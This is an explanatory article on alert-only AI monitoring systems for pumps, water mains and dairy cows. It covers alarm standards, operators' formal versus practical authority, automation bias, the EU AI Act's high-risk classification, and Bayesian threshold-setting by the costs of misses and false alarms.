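# Alert-only AI in factories, farms and water networks: operator authority and over-reliance

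## How an alert-only system works

An alert-only system monitors machines, animals or pipes through sensors and alerts a person when something looks wrong. It cannot act on what it monitors, for example by stopping a pump, closing a valve or treating a cow. Factories, water utilities and farms install these systems because their sensors produce far more readings than staff could check, and because a fault found early is usually cheaper to fix than a breakdown. Some systems compare a single reading with a fixed limit, while others use machine-learning models that combine many signals.

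The operator is the person who receives the alert and decides what to do, and may be a control-room operator, a maintenance technician, an inspector or a farmer. The design aims to leave authority with the operator, meaning both the right to decide and the information, time, skill and standing needed to use that right. How well it succeeds depends a good deal on what the operator can still find out without the system.

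### A pump, a water main and a cow

When the metal track in a factory pump's ball bearing begins to crack, each passing ball knocks against the damage, and a vibration sensor on the housing can register the knocks weeks before the pump fails. The alert goes to a maintenance technician or, in a larger plant, to a vibration analyst. Either one looks after many other machines and spends much of the day on planned jobs. The technician can check the alert fairly easily by studying the vibration trend, holding a portable meter against the housing, feeling for heat, listening, or taking a sample of the lubricant, but can only be certain of the damage once someone takes the pump apart.

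Water utilities divide their networks into district metered areas, zones whose inflow they measure. A burst main sharply raises the inflow and often lowers the pressure. The rise is clearest at night, when customers use little water. The system alerts a control-room operator, who is also watching reservoirs, pumping stations and treatment works across a whole region. The operator can compare neighbouring districts, look for customer complaints, and ask whether a fire crew has opened a hydrant. A crew with listening equipment must then go out to the street to find the hole. Messa, Acconciaioco and colleagues (2025), in *Two Phases Leakage Detection Strategy Supported by DMAs*, propose a system that also identifies the district first, then gives the crew a sequence of pipes to inspect, to limit inspection costs.

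The third case is a dairy cow with mastitis, an infection of the udder. Milk from the infected quarter is saltier, so it conducts electricity better, and the yield often falls. Sensors in a milking robot measure conductivity and yield at each milking, and the software puts the cow on an attention list. The farmer reads the list on a phone or an office screen between feeding, calving, fieldwork and repairs. To check an alert, the farmer has to find the cow, draw a few streams of milk from each teat, look for clots and feel the udder for heat and swelling. A mild infection may show none of these signs, so a clean check does not prove the alert wrong. A laboratory test can show whether the cow is infected, but the result takes time. On a farm without a robot, the person who attaches the milking cups can look at the udder and the first milk as part of the job.

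### One alert from sensor to record

ISO's *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines* (2007), an international standard for machine-monitoring software, divides the processing into six blocks: data acquisition, data manipulation, state detection, health assessment, prognostic assessment and advisory generation. The acquisition block turns the signal from a sensor, such as one on a pump, into digital records, each with a time and a data-quality mark such as "good", "bad" or "unknown". The mark matters because a loose cable can produce readings that resemble a machine fault, and a dead sensor can leave the screen free of alerts, as it would be for a healthy machine. Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, interviewed analysts at two large process companies in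 northern Sweden and at an equipment supplier. One of the main things the analysts wanted was fewer false alarms, particularly those from cable and sensor faults.

The next block converts the cleaned signal into features. For a bearing, software typically splits the vibration into its component frequencies and measures its strength at the frequencies at which balls would pass over a damaged spot. A model then combines the features into a score for how far the machine has moved from its normal state or how closely its condition resembles past failures. In the simplest systems, the score is just the vibration level.

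A score becomes an alert only when it crosses a threshold that someone has chosen. In the plants that Löwenmark and colleagues describe, analysts write the rules for each monitored component. The threshold can matter more than the model. *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (2025) applied two limits to the same vibration readings. A fixed engineering limit of 5.0 mm/s gave no alerts, while an adaptive limit of 1.64 mm/s gave 37. The adaptive limit was the 95th percentile of the readings themselves, so it would flag about one reading in twenty even if the pump was healthy.

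The false-alarm rate also depends on the number of sensors. *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025), a study of simulated leaks in water networks, compares ways of combining sensor readings. If each of *s* independent sensors gives a false alarm with probability *p*, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*s*. At 1% per sensor, twenty sensors reach about 18%. Designers can compensate by requiring a larger deviation before each sensor raises an alarm, but readings in one network tend to move together, so this correction is stricter than necessary and the system misses more real leaks. A single test on all the readings that accounts for their correlations lets designers set the overall false-alarm rate directly.

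The system then sends the message to a control-room display, a work list or a phone, and the operator checks it. This can be slow even when the operator never leaves the desk. In *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), practitioners said that reviewing one piece of equipment by hand takes roughly 20 to 30 minutes: about 5 for the maintenance records, 10 for sensor data in a second system, and 10 to 15 for alerts and trends in a third.

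After the check, the technician decides whether to dismiss the alert, monitor the bearing, order a part, book a repair or stop the pump immediately. Much of the information relevant to this choice may be missing from the data, such as whether a standby pump can take over or a shutdown is already due next week. In the deployment that O'Donncha and colleagues report, staff overrode the software mainly because of local knowledge or pending operational changes.

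Finally someone replaces the bearing and writes up the job. Industry has few reliable labels for which readings came from real faults, so Löwenmark and colleagues use these notes and work orders as a substitute. The records are lopsided, though, because an alert can lead to an inspection and a note, and normally neither happens without one. A missed fault is recorded only if the machine breaks down or someone happens to find the damage another way.

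### Where the automation stops

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides any task that people share with machines into four stages. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, which makes the scheme more useful than simply dividing tasks into manual and automatic.

| Stage | For the pump bearing | Who does it in an alert-only system |
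|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Measure vibration at the housing | System |
| Analysing information | Extract features, compute a score, compare it with the threshold | System |
| Choosing an action | Keep running, inspect, book a repair or stop the pump | Operator |
| Carrying out the action | Replace the bearing | Operator or repair crew |

An alert-only system in the strict sense stops after the second stage. In practice the boundary is a little less clear, because whoever sets the threshold has already decided which conditions deserve the operator's attention, and that is part of choosing an action. Some products also suggest what to do. The software that O'Donncha and colleagues describe explains the machine's condition and ranks a list of recommendations, which takes it into the third stage, but it does not reach the fourth because it triggers nothing by itself.

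Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A technician who used to make rounds and feel each machine's housing may now start the day from a list. The technician still makes the decisions, but the list has changed which machines they make decisions about.

### Alert, alarm, diagnosis, recommendation, control

In the broad sense, an alert is any message from the system that a condition may need attention. Process engineers use the word "alarm" more strictly. ISA-18.2, a standard of the International Society of Automation (ISA), and its international counterpart IEC 62682 reserve it for a signal to the operator of an "equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response", a wording given in *When is an "alarm" not an alarm* by the safety consultancy exida. IEC 62682 also defines an allowable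 response time, which is the longest the operator can take after the alarm appears to act and still avoid the consequence. The OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms* reproduces this definition.

ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 both use "alert" for something weaker than an alarm. In ISA-18.2, it is an abnormal condition that needs assessment or action but does not meet the criteria for an alarm. IEC 62682, as given by the OPC Foundation, describes it more loosely as a condition that "can require evaluation when time allows".

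The burst main can pass the test for an alarm, since water is escaping and the control-room operator can do something about it now. The bearing message fails because the bearing may have weeks left and because the message goes to a maintenance technician, while "operator" in these standards means the person running the process. exida does not count notifications meant for other roles as alarms. The standards don't apply to the cow example, because they cover the process industries. ISA's *Enhanced and Advanced Alarm Methods* (2012) notes that notifications from AI models that predict problems are often alerts, either because they aren't urgent or because the system cannot handle them as alarms.

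IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) calls for plants to justify and document their alarms, train people to respond to them, and monitor how many each console receives. ISA-18.2 defined alerts but gave no guidance on handling them, according to exida. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) has since added definitions and recommendations, including for messages to maintenance staff, engineers or management. Even with this guidance available, a plant can manage its alarms well and still send its technicians an unmanaged stream of AI alerts.

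A diagnosis adds a claim about what is wrong, for instance that the bearing's outer ring has cracked. *Standards for Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (2014) separates this from a prognosis, which forecasts further wear and failure. Both belong to the analysis stage. They save the operator work when they are right, but relying on a wrong one can lead the operator into a more specific mistake. *Modeling and Physics-Enhanced Fault Detection in Wastewater Pump Stations* (2025) explains that a fault in the pump may call for a crew that can lift it out, while a fault in the pipework may call for one that can flush the main, so a misdiagnosis sends the wrong people with the wrong parts. At one municipal station, about 95% of maintenance spending over five years of records went to repairs after a failure, and travel makes up a major portion of maintenance costs.

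A recommendation names an action, such as replacing the bearing at the next planned stop, and leaves the operator to accept or refuse it, whereas automatic control takes the action itself. A pump can have both an alert-only system and an automatic trip, a protective device that stops the machine when a reading passes a set limit. *Standards for Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* notes that engineers set the alert and alarm limits below the trip point so that maintenance can start before damage or failure. If the operator misses a fault, the trip can still protect the machine, but only if the fault shows in the reading it monitors. In the examples here, neither the water main nor the cow has automatic protection like this.

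### The four outcomes

At any moment the fault is either there or not, and the system either sends an alert or stays silent. That gives four outcomes.

| | Fault present | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hit: the bearing is failing and the technician gets a message | False alarm: a loose cable produces a message about a sound bearing |
| Silence | Miss: the bearing is failing and no message comes | Correct silence: the bearing is sound and no message comes |

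Lowering the threshold generally turns some misses into hits and some correct silences into false alarms. Raising it does the reverse. Designers tend to accept the extra false alarms. In *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025) describe this as common practice across fields and say it causes fatigue and adds to workload. Löwenmark and colleagues put the share of informative alarms in machine monitoring below 20%, though they cite no source for the figure. How often each outcome occurs depends on both the threshold and the base rate, which is the share of cases the system examines that involve the fault.

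Herdt and colleagues distinguish false alarms from nuisance alarms by validity. A false alarm reports something that is not happening, while a nuisance alarm may be accurate but has no value to the person who receives it. For example, if a technician has already ordered a new bearing, a tenth message about the old one is accurate but a nuisance.

The four outcomes differ in how easily the operator can discover them. Checking the pump will usually expose a false alarm. A miss and a correct silence look identical on the screen, so the operator can tell them apart only by examining a machine, a street or a cow that the system has not flagged. Few workplaces have time to do much of this. O'Donncha and colleagues evaluated their software on about 1,500 pieces of equipment at 14 sites. Reviewing them all once by hand, at 20 to 30 minutes each, would take between 500 and 750 hours, while the software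 needs 15 to 30 seconds for each. The researchers still call human validation essential, but the software saves time because a person no longer has to gather and compare the evidence.

Herdt and colleagues describe an alarm as a backup to the operator's own monitoring. That description fits less well once the technician has stopped making daily rounds or the robot has taken over the milking. Operators are supposed to catch the system's errors, but they increasingly have only the system's own output to check. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber-security agencies, warn in their guidance on AI in industrial equipment that when the AI misses something critical to safety, operators who depend on it may miss it too.

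## What it takes for the operator to keep authority

The operator of an alert-only system has formal authority, meaning that only the operator can act on what the system reports. Practical authority, the ability to use that position, also requires time, skill, some information from outside the system, and enough standing to disagree with the software without being penalized later. A technician with full formal authority has little practical authority to dismiss alerts if a dozen arrive before lunch and the plant manager questions each one closed without a repair.

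*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a framework for human oversight. In this framework, a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to do something about it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer list, taken from Sterz and colleagues. On this view, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it), self-control (they are not exhausted or drunk, for example) and fitting intentions (they want to do the job properly).

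Alert-only design leaves causal power over the equipment with the technician, who can stop the pump when the software cannot. Its effect on epistemic access is mixed, because a correct alert adds knowledge, but a technician who has given up the daily round knows less about the machines the system has not flagged. Self-control and intentions depend far more on shifts, workload and management than on what the software can do. Standing is not listed separately, though it arguably belongs under causal power, since a technician who can press the stop button but expects a reprimand for the lost production has less power than the controls alone would provide.

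Faas and colleagues also ran four workshops that show how a shortage of time weakens authority. People with backgrounds in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI system that had graded student tests. They were free to disagree with any mark, but this did not help them much because they had only 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards they asked for, among other things, a clearer idea of their role and more insight into how the AI reached its marks. Grading differs greatly from pump maintenance, and the workshops collected design ideas but did not measure how many errors people caught.

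### The argument for alert-only design

Written out in steps, the case for alert-only design runs as follows.

1. The system cannot act on the process.
2. So every action on the process is the operator's.
3. So the operator keeps authority over the process.
4. So someone catches the system's errors before they do harm.

An engineer can check an alert-only system's connections and permissions to verify that it cannot act. The operator then keeps formal authority, but that does not ensure that anyone catches errors. Practical authority would give the operator a fair chance of catching them, but it requires information, time, skill and standing, which do not come from being the only one who can act.

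Suppose that control-room software groups the alarms that follow a burst water main. Low pressure at several points, high inflow to the district and a pump running harder than usual may all have the same cause, so the software shows a one-line summary and hides the individual alarms. The operator still takes every action on the network, but the software determines which alarms the operator sees. If one of the hidden alarms came from a pump that was failing for an unrelated reason, the operator would leave that pump alone without having decided to. The operator can't catch the mistake from the summary, because it looks the same whether the grouping is right or wrong.

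Operators also lose practical authority when the system shows every alarm and they arrive faster than anyone can assess them. Good grouping can restore some of that authority, but much depends on whether the display shows that it is holding alarms back and lets the operator open the group to read them. It also matters who approved the grouping rule, because that person now shares in decisions that formally belong to the control room.

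When a system recommends an action and offers one-click approval, whether it is still alert-only depends on what the click does. If the click sends a command to the pump, the system has a route to the equipment and is no longer strictly alert-only. If it only sends a job to the maintenance planner, the system still cannot act on the process. Parasuraman and colleagues, whose four stages of automation separate analysis from action, also give a ten-level scale for decisions, which puts a system that suggests one option at level 4 and one that carries out its suggestion once a person approves at level 5.

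The operator formally approves each recommendation, but may not give it much thought. Accepting one takes a second, while refusing one with good reason takes a proper check, which the practitioners consulted by O'Donncha and colleagues put at 20 to 30 minutes for one piece of equipment. An operator who does nothing else can complete 16 to 24 such checks in an eight-hour shift. With 40 recommendations to clear, the operator must decide some without a full check, but all 40 will still be recorded as human decisions. More time would help, though experiments on automation bias suggest that people also follow wrong advice when they could have checked it.

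An alert that automatically opens a work order doesn't control the pump, but it does commit the maintenance department's resources. The order takes up a crew's hours, may reserve a bearing from the stores, and may set a date for stopping the machine, all without a decision by the operator. The operator may be able to cancel the order, but the job now goes ahead unless somebody objects, whereas before somebody had to decide to start it. Some authority over the schedule has passed to whoever wrote the rule that turns a score into an order. In one respect this arrangement is better than one-click approval, because it sends a person to the machine, and that person may find that the bearing is sound. But a crew that spends the week on automatic orders has less time for machines without an alert.

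Finally, suppose that the bearing is failing and the system gives no alert. Only the operator can act, but the operator has no reason to. To catch the fault, the operator needs another source of information, which alert-only design does not provide. The design may even weaken such sources, since experiments on automation complacency have found that people tend to monitor a system less once it has proved reliable.

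The alert-only design protects against false alarms because an alarm cannot by itself stop a pump or close a valve, so an operator who doubts it can check first. An attacker who takes over the software can mislead the operator but cannot use it to move the equipment directly. However, an alert-only system is no safer than one with full control when it misses a fault, because neither responds to a fault it has not detected.

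### Read-only access and other technical limits

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2025) is voluntary guidance for companies that run critical infrastructure. Nine government agencies from seven countries published it jointly on 3 December 2025. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. The guidance is based on expert judgement rather than trials of the measures it recommends, but it is the most detailed official account of how to keep an AI system from acting on a plant's equipment.

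The simplest measure is read-only access, which the agencies use in their example of a predictive-maintenance system. The software can read vibration or temperature data but cannot change a set point or start a motor. However, read-only access is usually a software permission, so an administrator, or an attacker with the administrator's password, can change it.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a push-based design, in which a computer inside the plant network sends selected readings, or summaries of them, to a server outside, and the AI works on that copy. The AI has no standing connection into the plant, so it does not become a lasting route for attackers. Where data has to go on to the company's business network, the agencies advise one-way transfer through a staging area that staff can audit. The strictest form is a data diode, a link with only a transmitter at the plant end and only a receiver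 at the other.

A strict one-way link creates a problem because the alert has to come back to a person. The agencies would ideally like dashboards that track the AI's performance to appear in the operators' existing control displays, but a data diode leaves no path back to those displays. The plant then needs either a separate screen, which the operator must remember to look at, or a second, tightly controlled route for messages, which gives up some of the isolation. A separate screen does little harm for the bearing, where a technician reads a work list in an office, but it could delay the response to the burst main.

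For AI systems that only advise, the agencies suggest putting the recommendations through the plant's existing change management process. There, someone typically writes a request, an engineer reviews its effects on the rest of the plant, a named person approves it, and the planner schedules it. This is slower than a one-click approval, but it gives the decision to people who already have the time and standing to say no. The process suits repairs that can wait, such as replacing a bearing with weeks of life left. A control-room operator dealing with a burst pipe cannot wait for a review meeting, so a water utility would have to agree in advance what the operator may do in response to an alert.

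The guidance also advises infrastructure companies to specify in their contracts when they can disable AI features, "with control given to the operator". In context, "operator" seems to mean the company that runs the infrastructure, not the person at the desk. A plant could follow this advice fully and still leave its technicians with no way to turn off an AI monitor that produces nonsense.

An off switch also does less for an alert-only system than for one that controls equipment, because there is no automatic action to stop. Turning the system off only stops the alerts, and it then looks as if the pump is fine unless the display clearly shows that nobody is monitoring it. Someone then has to take over the monitoring. The agencies therefore want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual work, and they advise companies to set performance thresholds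 below which this happens. For the bearing, the fallback might be a fixed vibration limit plus a weekly round with a portable meter. This works only if the plant still owns the meter and someone knows how to use it.

The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose these manual skills. They recommend training people to check the AI's output against other sources, including temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is invalid. This advice does more for the operator's practical authority than the network measures do. It is also harder to carry out, because skills need regular practice, whereas a one-way link only has to be installed once.

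The agencies are firmest about large language models, the kind of AI that generates text. Because these models can fabricate plausible but false information, the agencies conclude that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. That judgement was about the models of late 2025. Read narrowly, it does not cover a model that only summarises alerts for a technician, who still makes the decision. Such a model could still cause harm by inventing a convincing explanation of why a bearing is healthy. The agencies list false information given to decision makers as a cause of unsafe conditions and equipment damage.

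The last measure is a timestamped log of the system's inputs and outputs that records the AI under an identity distinct from any human user's. An analyst can use the log to check whether the system sent an alert before a pump failed. The analyst can also search the inputs for signs of a fault that the system missed, but only after someone learns that the fault existed. A log of the AI does not show whether the operator had time to read the alert or what else was on the screen.

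Missed faults are also easy to overlook in planning. The guidance includes a fictional assessment of an AI system meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The assessment lists the risk that a wrong prediction could lead staff to replace equipment too early, but not the risk that a generator fails without warning, even though the agencies discuss missed faults elsewhere in the document.

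### How the EU AI Act treats an alert-only tool

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions, as alert-only systems do. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

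These articles cover much of what operators need to keep authority in practice, but they leave gaps. Knowing about automation bias does not necessarily protect overseers from it, and Article 14 sets no test of how many errors they catch. The articles also apply only to high-risk systems, so the main legal question for a factory or water utility is whether an alert-only tool counts as high-risk.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that serve as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, interpret water supply as covering both drinking water and waste water. Under the draft, these systems are high-risk only if the organisation using them is a "critical entity", a status that national governments assign under a separate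 directive. The same burst detector could therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at another.

The Commission says that keeping a human in charge does not change a system's classification, which depends on its intended purpose. A provider cannot make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", so an alert-only design is not enough by itself. The human's role can matter only where a provider claims an exemption, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task.

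An alert-only system would have difficulty qualifying for that exemption. In the Commission's reading, a preparatory task can supply general background, but not a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case at hand. An alert that a particular district probably has a burst main is such an evaluation. Ranking information or labelling it as more or less useful also goes beyond a narrow procedural task, so software that hides or sorts alarms would have difficulty qualifying too. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, likewise predicts that the exemption will be of little use for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than support work.

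The Commission requires a safety component to have a direct protective function and excludes systems that are "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented". But its list of safety functions includes monitoring for dangerous situations and detecting worn parts that need maintenance, which many alert-only systems do, and it gives examples of such systems that qualify and others that don't.

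| Example in the Commission's draft | High-risk? | Reason or purpose given |
|---|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | Meets the definition of a safety component |
| Recognition of heavy objects on vulnerable bridges | Yes | If it fails, staff may not detect a potential collapse in time |
| Anomaly detection for an electricity grid, supporting decisions on stability or shutdown | Yes | Concerns critical functions |
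| Warnings of coming outages to a grid control centre | No | One precaution among several, and not essential for safe operation |
| Predictive maintenance for a gas pipeline | No | Other safety systems work independently |
| Patrol robots in a heating plant | No | Can only detect, not intervene |

The most important example here is water-pressure monitoring. Recital 55 of the Act mentions systems that do this, which shows that a device can be a safety component without controlling anything. A burst detector that analyses pressure and inflow is very similar. But the heating-plant robots also only detect, and the Commission treats this as a reason to exclude them.

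The grid and bridge examples also differ in the errors they cover. The Commission explains that outage warnings are not high-risk because a wrong warning does not create an outage. This reasoning covers false alarms but not outages that operators fail to prevent because the system gave no warning. In the bridge example, the Commission does consider a missed warning, and it classes the system as high-risk. A provider who considered only false alarms could conclude that almost any alert-only system is harmless.

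The most workable way to reconcile the examples is to consider what else protects the equipment, since the Commission tells providers to take backup systems into account. A bearing monitor on a water pump with an independent automatic trip would then be less likely to count as a safety component than a burst detector with no backup. This approach is weakest when the backup is people. Providers assess a system's intended use before they put it on the market, when the utility's staff may still be making their own checks. If the staff later drop those checks because the system seems reliable, the backup is gone, and this way of classifying systems doesn't ensure that anyone notices.

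The law has also changed since the Commission wrote its draft. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (official text reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under its new definition of a safety component, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or quality control is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Alerting as such is not on the list of exclusions. A leak detector that a utility buys purely to save water may fall outside the definition, while one meant to prevent flooding or contamination probably falls inside it.

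The Omnibus kept the wording of Article 14 but postponed its application. According to the European Parliament's summary, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products as a safety component apply from 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the infrastructure list. However, Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives 2 August 2028 as the start of the new exclusion for non-safety uses. The status of borderline infrastructure tools may therefore be uncertain for eight months.

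According to McCann FitzGerald, the EU AI Act's duties do not apply to infrastructure systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly. Existing systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which could affect municipal water utilities. The Commission plans to adopt its final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, and could still change how some of the examples are classified.

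The Act's high-risk rules are less likely to apply to alert systems in factories and on farms. A monitor on a factory pump is not on the infrastructure list, though it could be high-risk as a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under EU product law. None of the eight areas on the Act's list of high-risk uses covers livestock. For a farmer who receives a mastitis alert, the legal duty to inspect animals daily is likely to matter much more than Article 14.

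### Responsibility without control

The most serious objection to alert-only design is that formal authority can leave operators with the blame for errors they had no real chance of catching. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control-room light led operators to think a relief valve had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it, and the valve had stuck open.

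Alert-only systems invite this kind of blame because their central promise is that the human decides. If a technician dismisses a correct alert or approves a wrong recommendation, the log records the decision and the technician's name. If the system misses a fault, the supplier can point out that the manual told staff to continue their own inspections, even if the plant bought the system to cut them. Gaube and colleagues argue more generally that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

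Defenders of alert-only design can answer that this objection is to how organisations assign blame, and that giving the system control would not fix that. A person who supervises an automatic controller can also be blamed, often with less time to step in. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. With an alert about a bearing, a technician who has the right support could have days or weeks to find out that the alert is wrong. On this view, organisations should provide that support and hold operators responsible only to the extent that they had it.

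Other people who had some control can also bear responsibility. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight covers single outputs. In systemic oversight, developers and others watch performance over time and can retrain the system or change the task. Compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. For the missed bearing fault, this would mean asking who set the threshold, who reviewed the misses and who cancelled the daily rounds before asking why the technician did not stop the pump. The AI Act similarly places its duties on the companies that provide and use high-risk systems, not on the individual at the screen. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to define roles before an incident, partly to avoid confusion over responsibility afterwards.

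This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on organisations doing things that alert-only design does not require. After a failure, the evidence against the operator is easy to find because the software collected it automatically. Evidence about workload, missing training or a manager's impatience with dismissed alerts is scattered or was never recorded. To judge its technicians fairly, a plant would have to record how many alerts each of them received, how long a proper check takes, and which inspections it had stopped since installing the system.

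## What an alert and a silence tell the operator

Knowing how many of a system's alerts are false helps a manager judge a technician who dismissed a correct one. If four in five are false, the technician can reasonably doubt each alert. Yet when the same system is silent, it can be right more than 99.9% of the time. Both figures come from a short calculation that starts with how well the system separates faulty machines from healthy ones.

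### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar research and was taken up by psychologists in the 1950s, covers any task that turns uncertain evidence into a yes or a no. For the pump bearing, the evidence is a score the software computes from vibration. Cracked bearings usually score higher than intact ones, but an intact bearing in a heavily loaded pump can outscore a cracked bearing in a lightly loaded one. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the overlap with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In its example, normal eyes range from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either.

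Sensitivity describes how well the scores separate the two groups. The usual measure is *d*′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, assuming that both groups follow bell curves of the same width. Engineers can calculate it from the hit rate (the share of faults that trigger an alert) and the false-alarm rate (the share of healthy cases that do):

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

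Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Better sensors or a better model can raise *d*′.

Moving the decision threshold leaves *d*′ unchanged and only trades misses against false alarms. In a breast screening example from Swets and colleagues, radiologists who act on a 2% chance of cancer instead of 5% might find 95 of every 100 cancers instead of 80, but would also wrongly flag 50 of every 100 healthy women instead of 20.

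### The odds after an alert and after a silence

Consider a hypothetical pump monitor. A fault is present in 1 of every 200 checks, the system detects 90% of faults, and it gives a false alarm in 2% of healthy cases. Its *d*′ is about 3.3. The base rate is realistic for some equipment: *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) lists public datasets with anomaly rates of 0.6% for a Bosch production line and 1% for hard drives. Over 10,000 checks, the expected results are:

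| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 | 199 | 244 |
| Silence | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value, or the share of alerts that point to a real fault, is 45 out of 244, about 18%. Only 5 of the 9,756 silences hide a fault, or about 1 in 1,950. Bayes' rule gives the same answers for any base rate *p*, hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*:

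P(fault | alert) = *hp* / [*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

P(fault | silence) = (1 − *h*)*p* / [(1 − *h*)*p* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)]

A technician who checks every alert will find nothing wrong about four times in five, while one who skips a machine that hasn't sent an alert will almost never miss a fault. Experience therefore makes the system's alerts look untrustworthy and its silence look almost perfectly reliable.

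An alert raises the chance of a fault from 1 in 200 to almost 1 in 5, so it is very informative even though most alerts are false. Silence is usually correct mostly because faults are rare. If someone unplugged the monitor, its silence would still be correct 199 times out of 200. The working monitor improves this from 99.5% to 99.95%, but it still misses five faults, a tenth of the total.

The time needed for checking makes the difference larger. Practitioners told O'Donncha and colleagues that checking a machine takes 20 to 30 minutes. At that rate, a technician would spend roughly two to three hours checking alerts for each real fault found, but between 650 and 980 hours checking machines without alerts to find one missed fault. A plant that wants to know its miss rate can therefore check only a sample of those machines.

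### Setting the threshold by cost

Suppose the software estimates that a bearing has a probability *q* of being faulty. Staying silent has an expected cost of *q* times the cost of a miss. Sending an alert has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) times the cost of a false alarm. The alert is the cheaper choice when

*q* ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

*From Data to Decision* (2025) uses this rule for equipment failures in optical networks, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses it for computer-security alerts. The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten bearings with a 10% estimate is faulty.

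If a missed bearing fault costs €5,000 and a wasted check costs €50, the system should alert the technician whenever the probability of a fault is above 50 / 5,050, or about 1%. The table applies these costs to the hypothetical monitor at different thresholds, with *d*′ and the base rate fixed. The last column counts missed faults and wasted checks.

| Faults detected | False-alarm rate | Alerts per 10,000 checks | Alerts that are real | Silences that hide a fault | Cost |
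|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.25% | 60 | 59% | 1 in 660 | €76,000 |
| 90% | 2% | 244 | 18% | 1 in 1,950 | €35,000 |
| 93% | 3% | 350 | 13% | 1 in 2,700 | €33,000 |
| 99% | 16% | 1,607 | 3% | 1 in 16,800 | €80,000 |

The cheapest setting detects 93% of faults, although 87% of its alerts are false. A well-designed system can therefore produce many false alarms. If a miss cost €50,000, the best setting would detect 98% of faults, and only about 4% of alerts would be real. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) similarly assumes that a missed failure costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. For that ratio, the formula gives a threshold of about 2%.

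Designers who fear misses in effect assign them a very high cost, which may not match the plant's actual loss. A supplier has good reason to worry about being blamed for a ruined pump, while the customer's technicians spend their time on the false alarms. The rule also treats each check as separate, but the same few technicians have to deal with all 1,607 alerts, and each false one can make them less likely to believe the next. Parasuraman and Riley write in *Humans and Automation* (1997) that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect automation, often because designers ignored the base rate when they chose between false alarms and misses.

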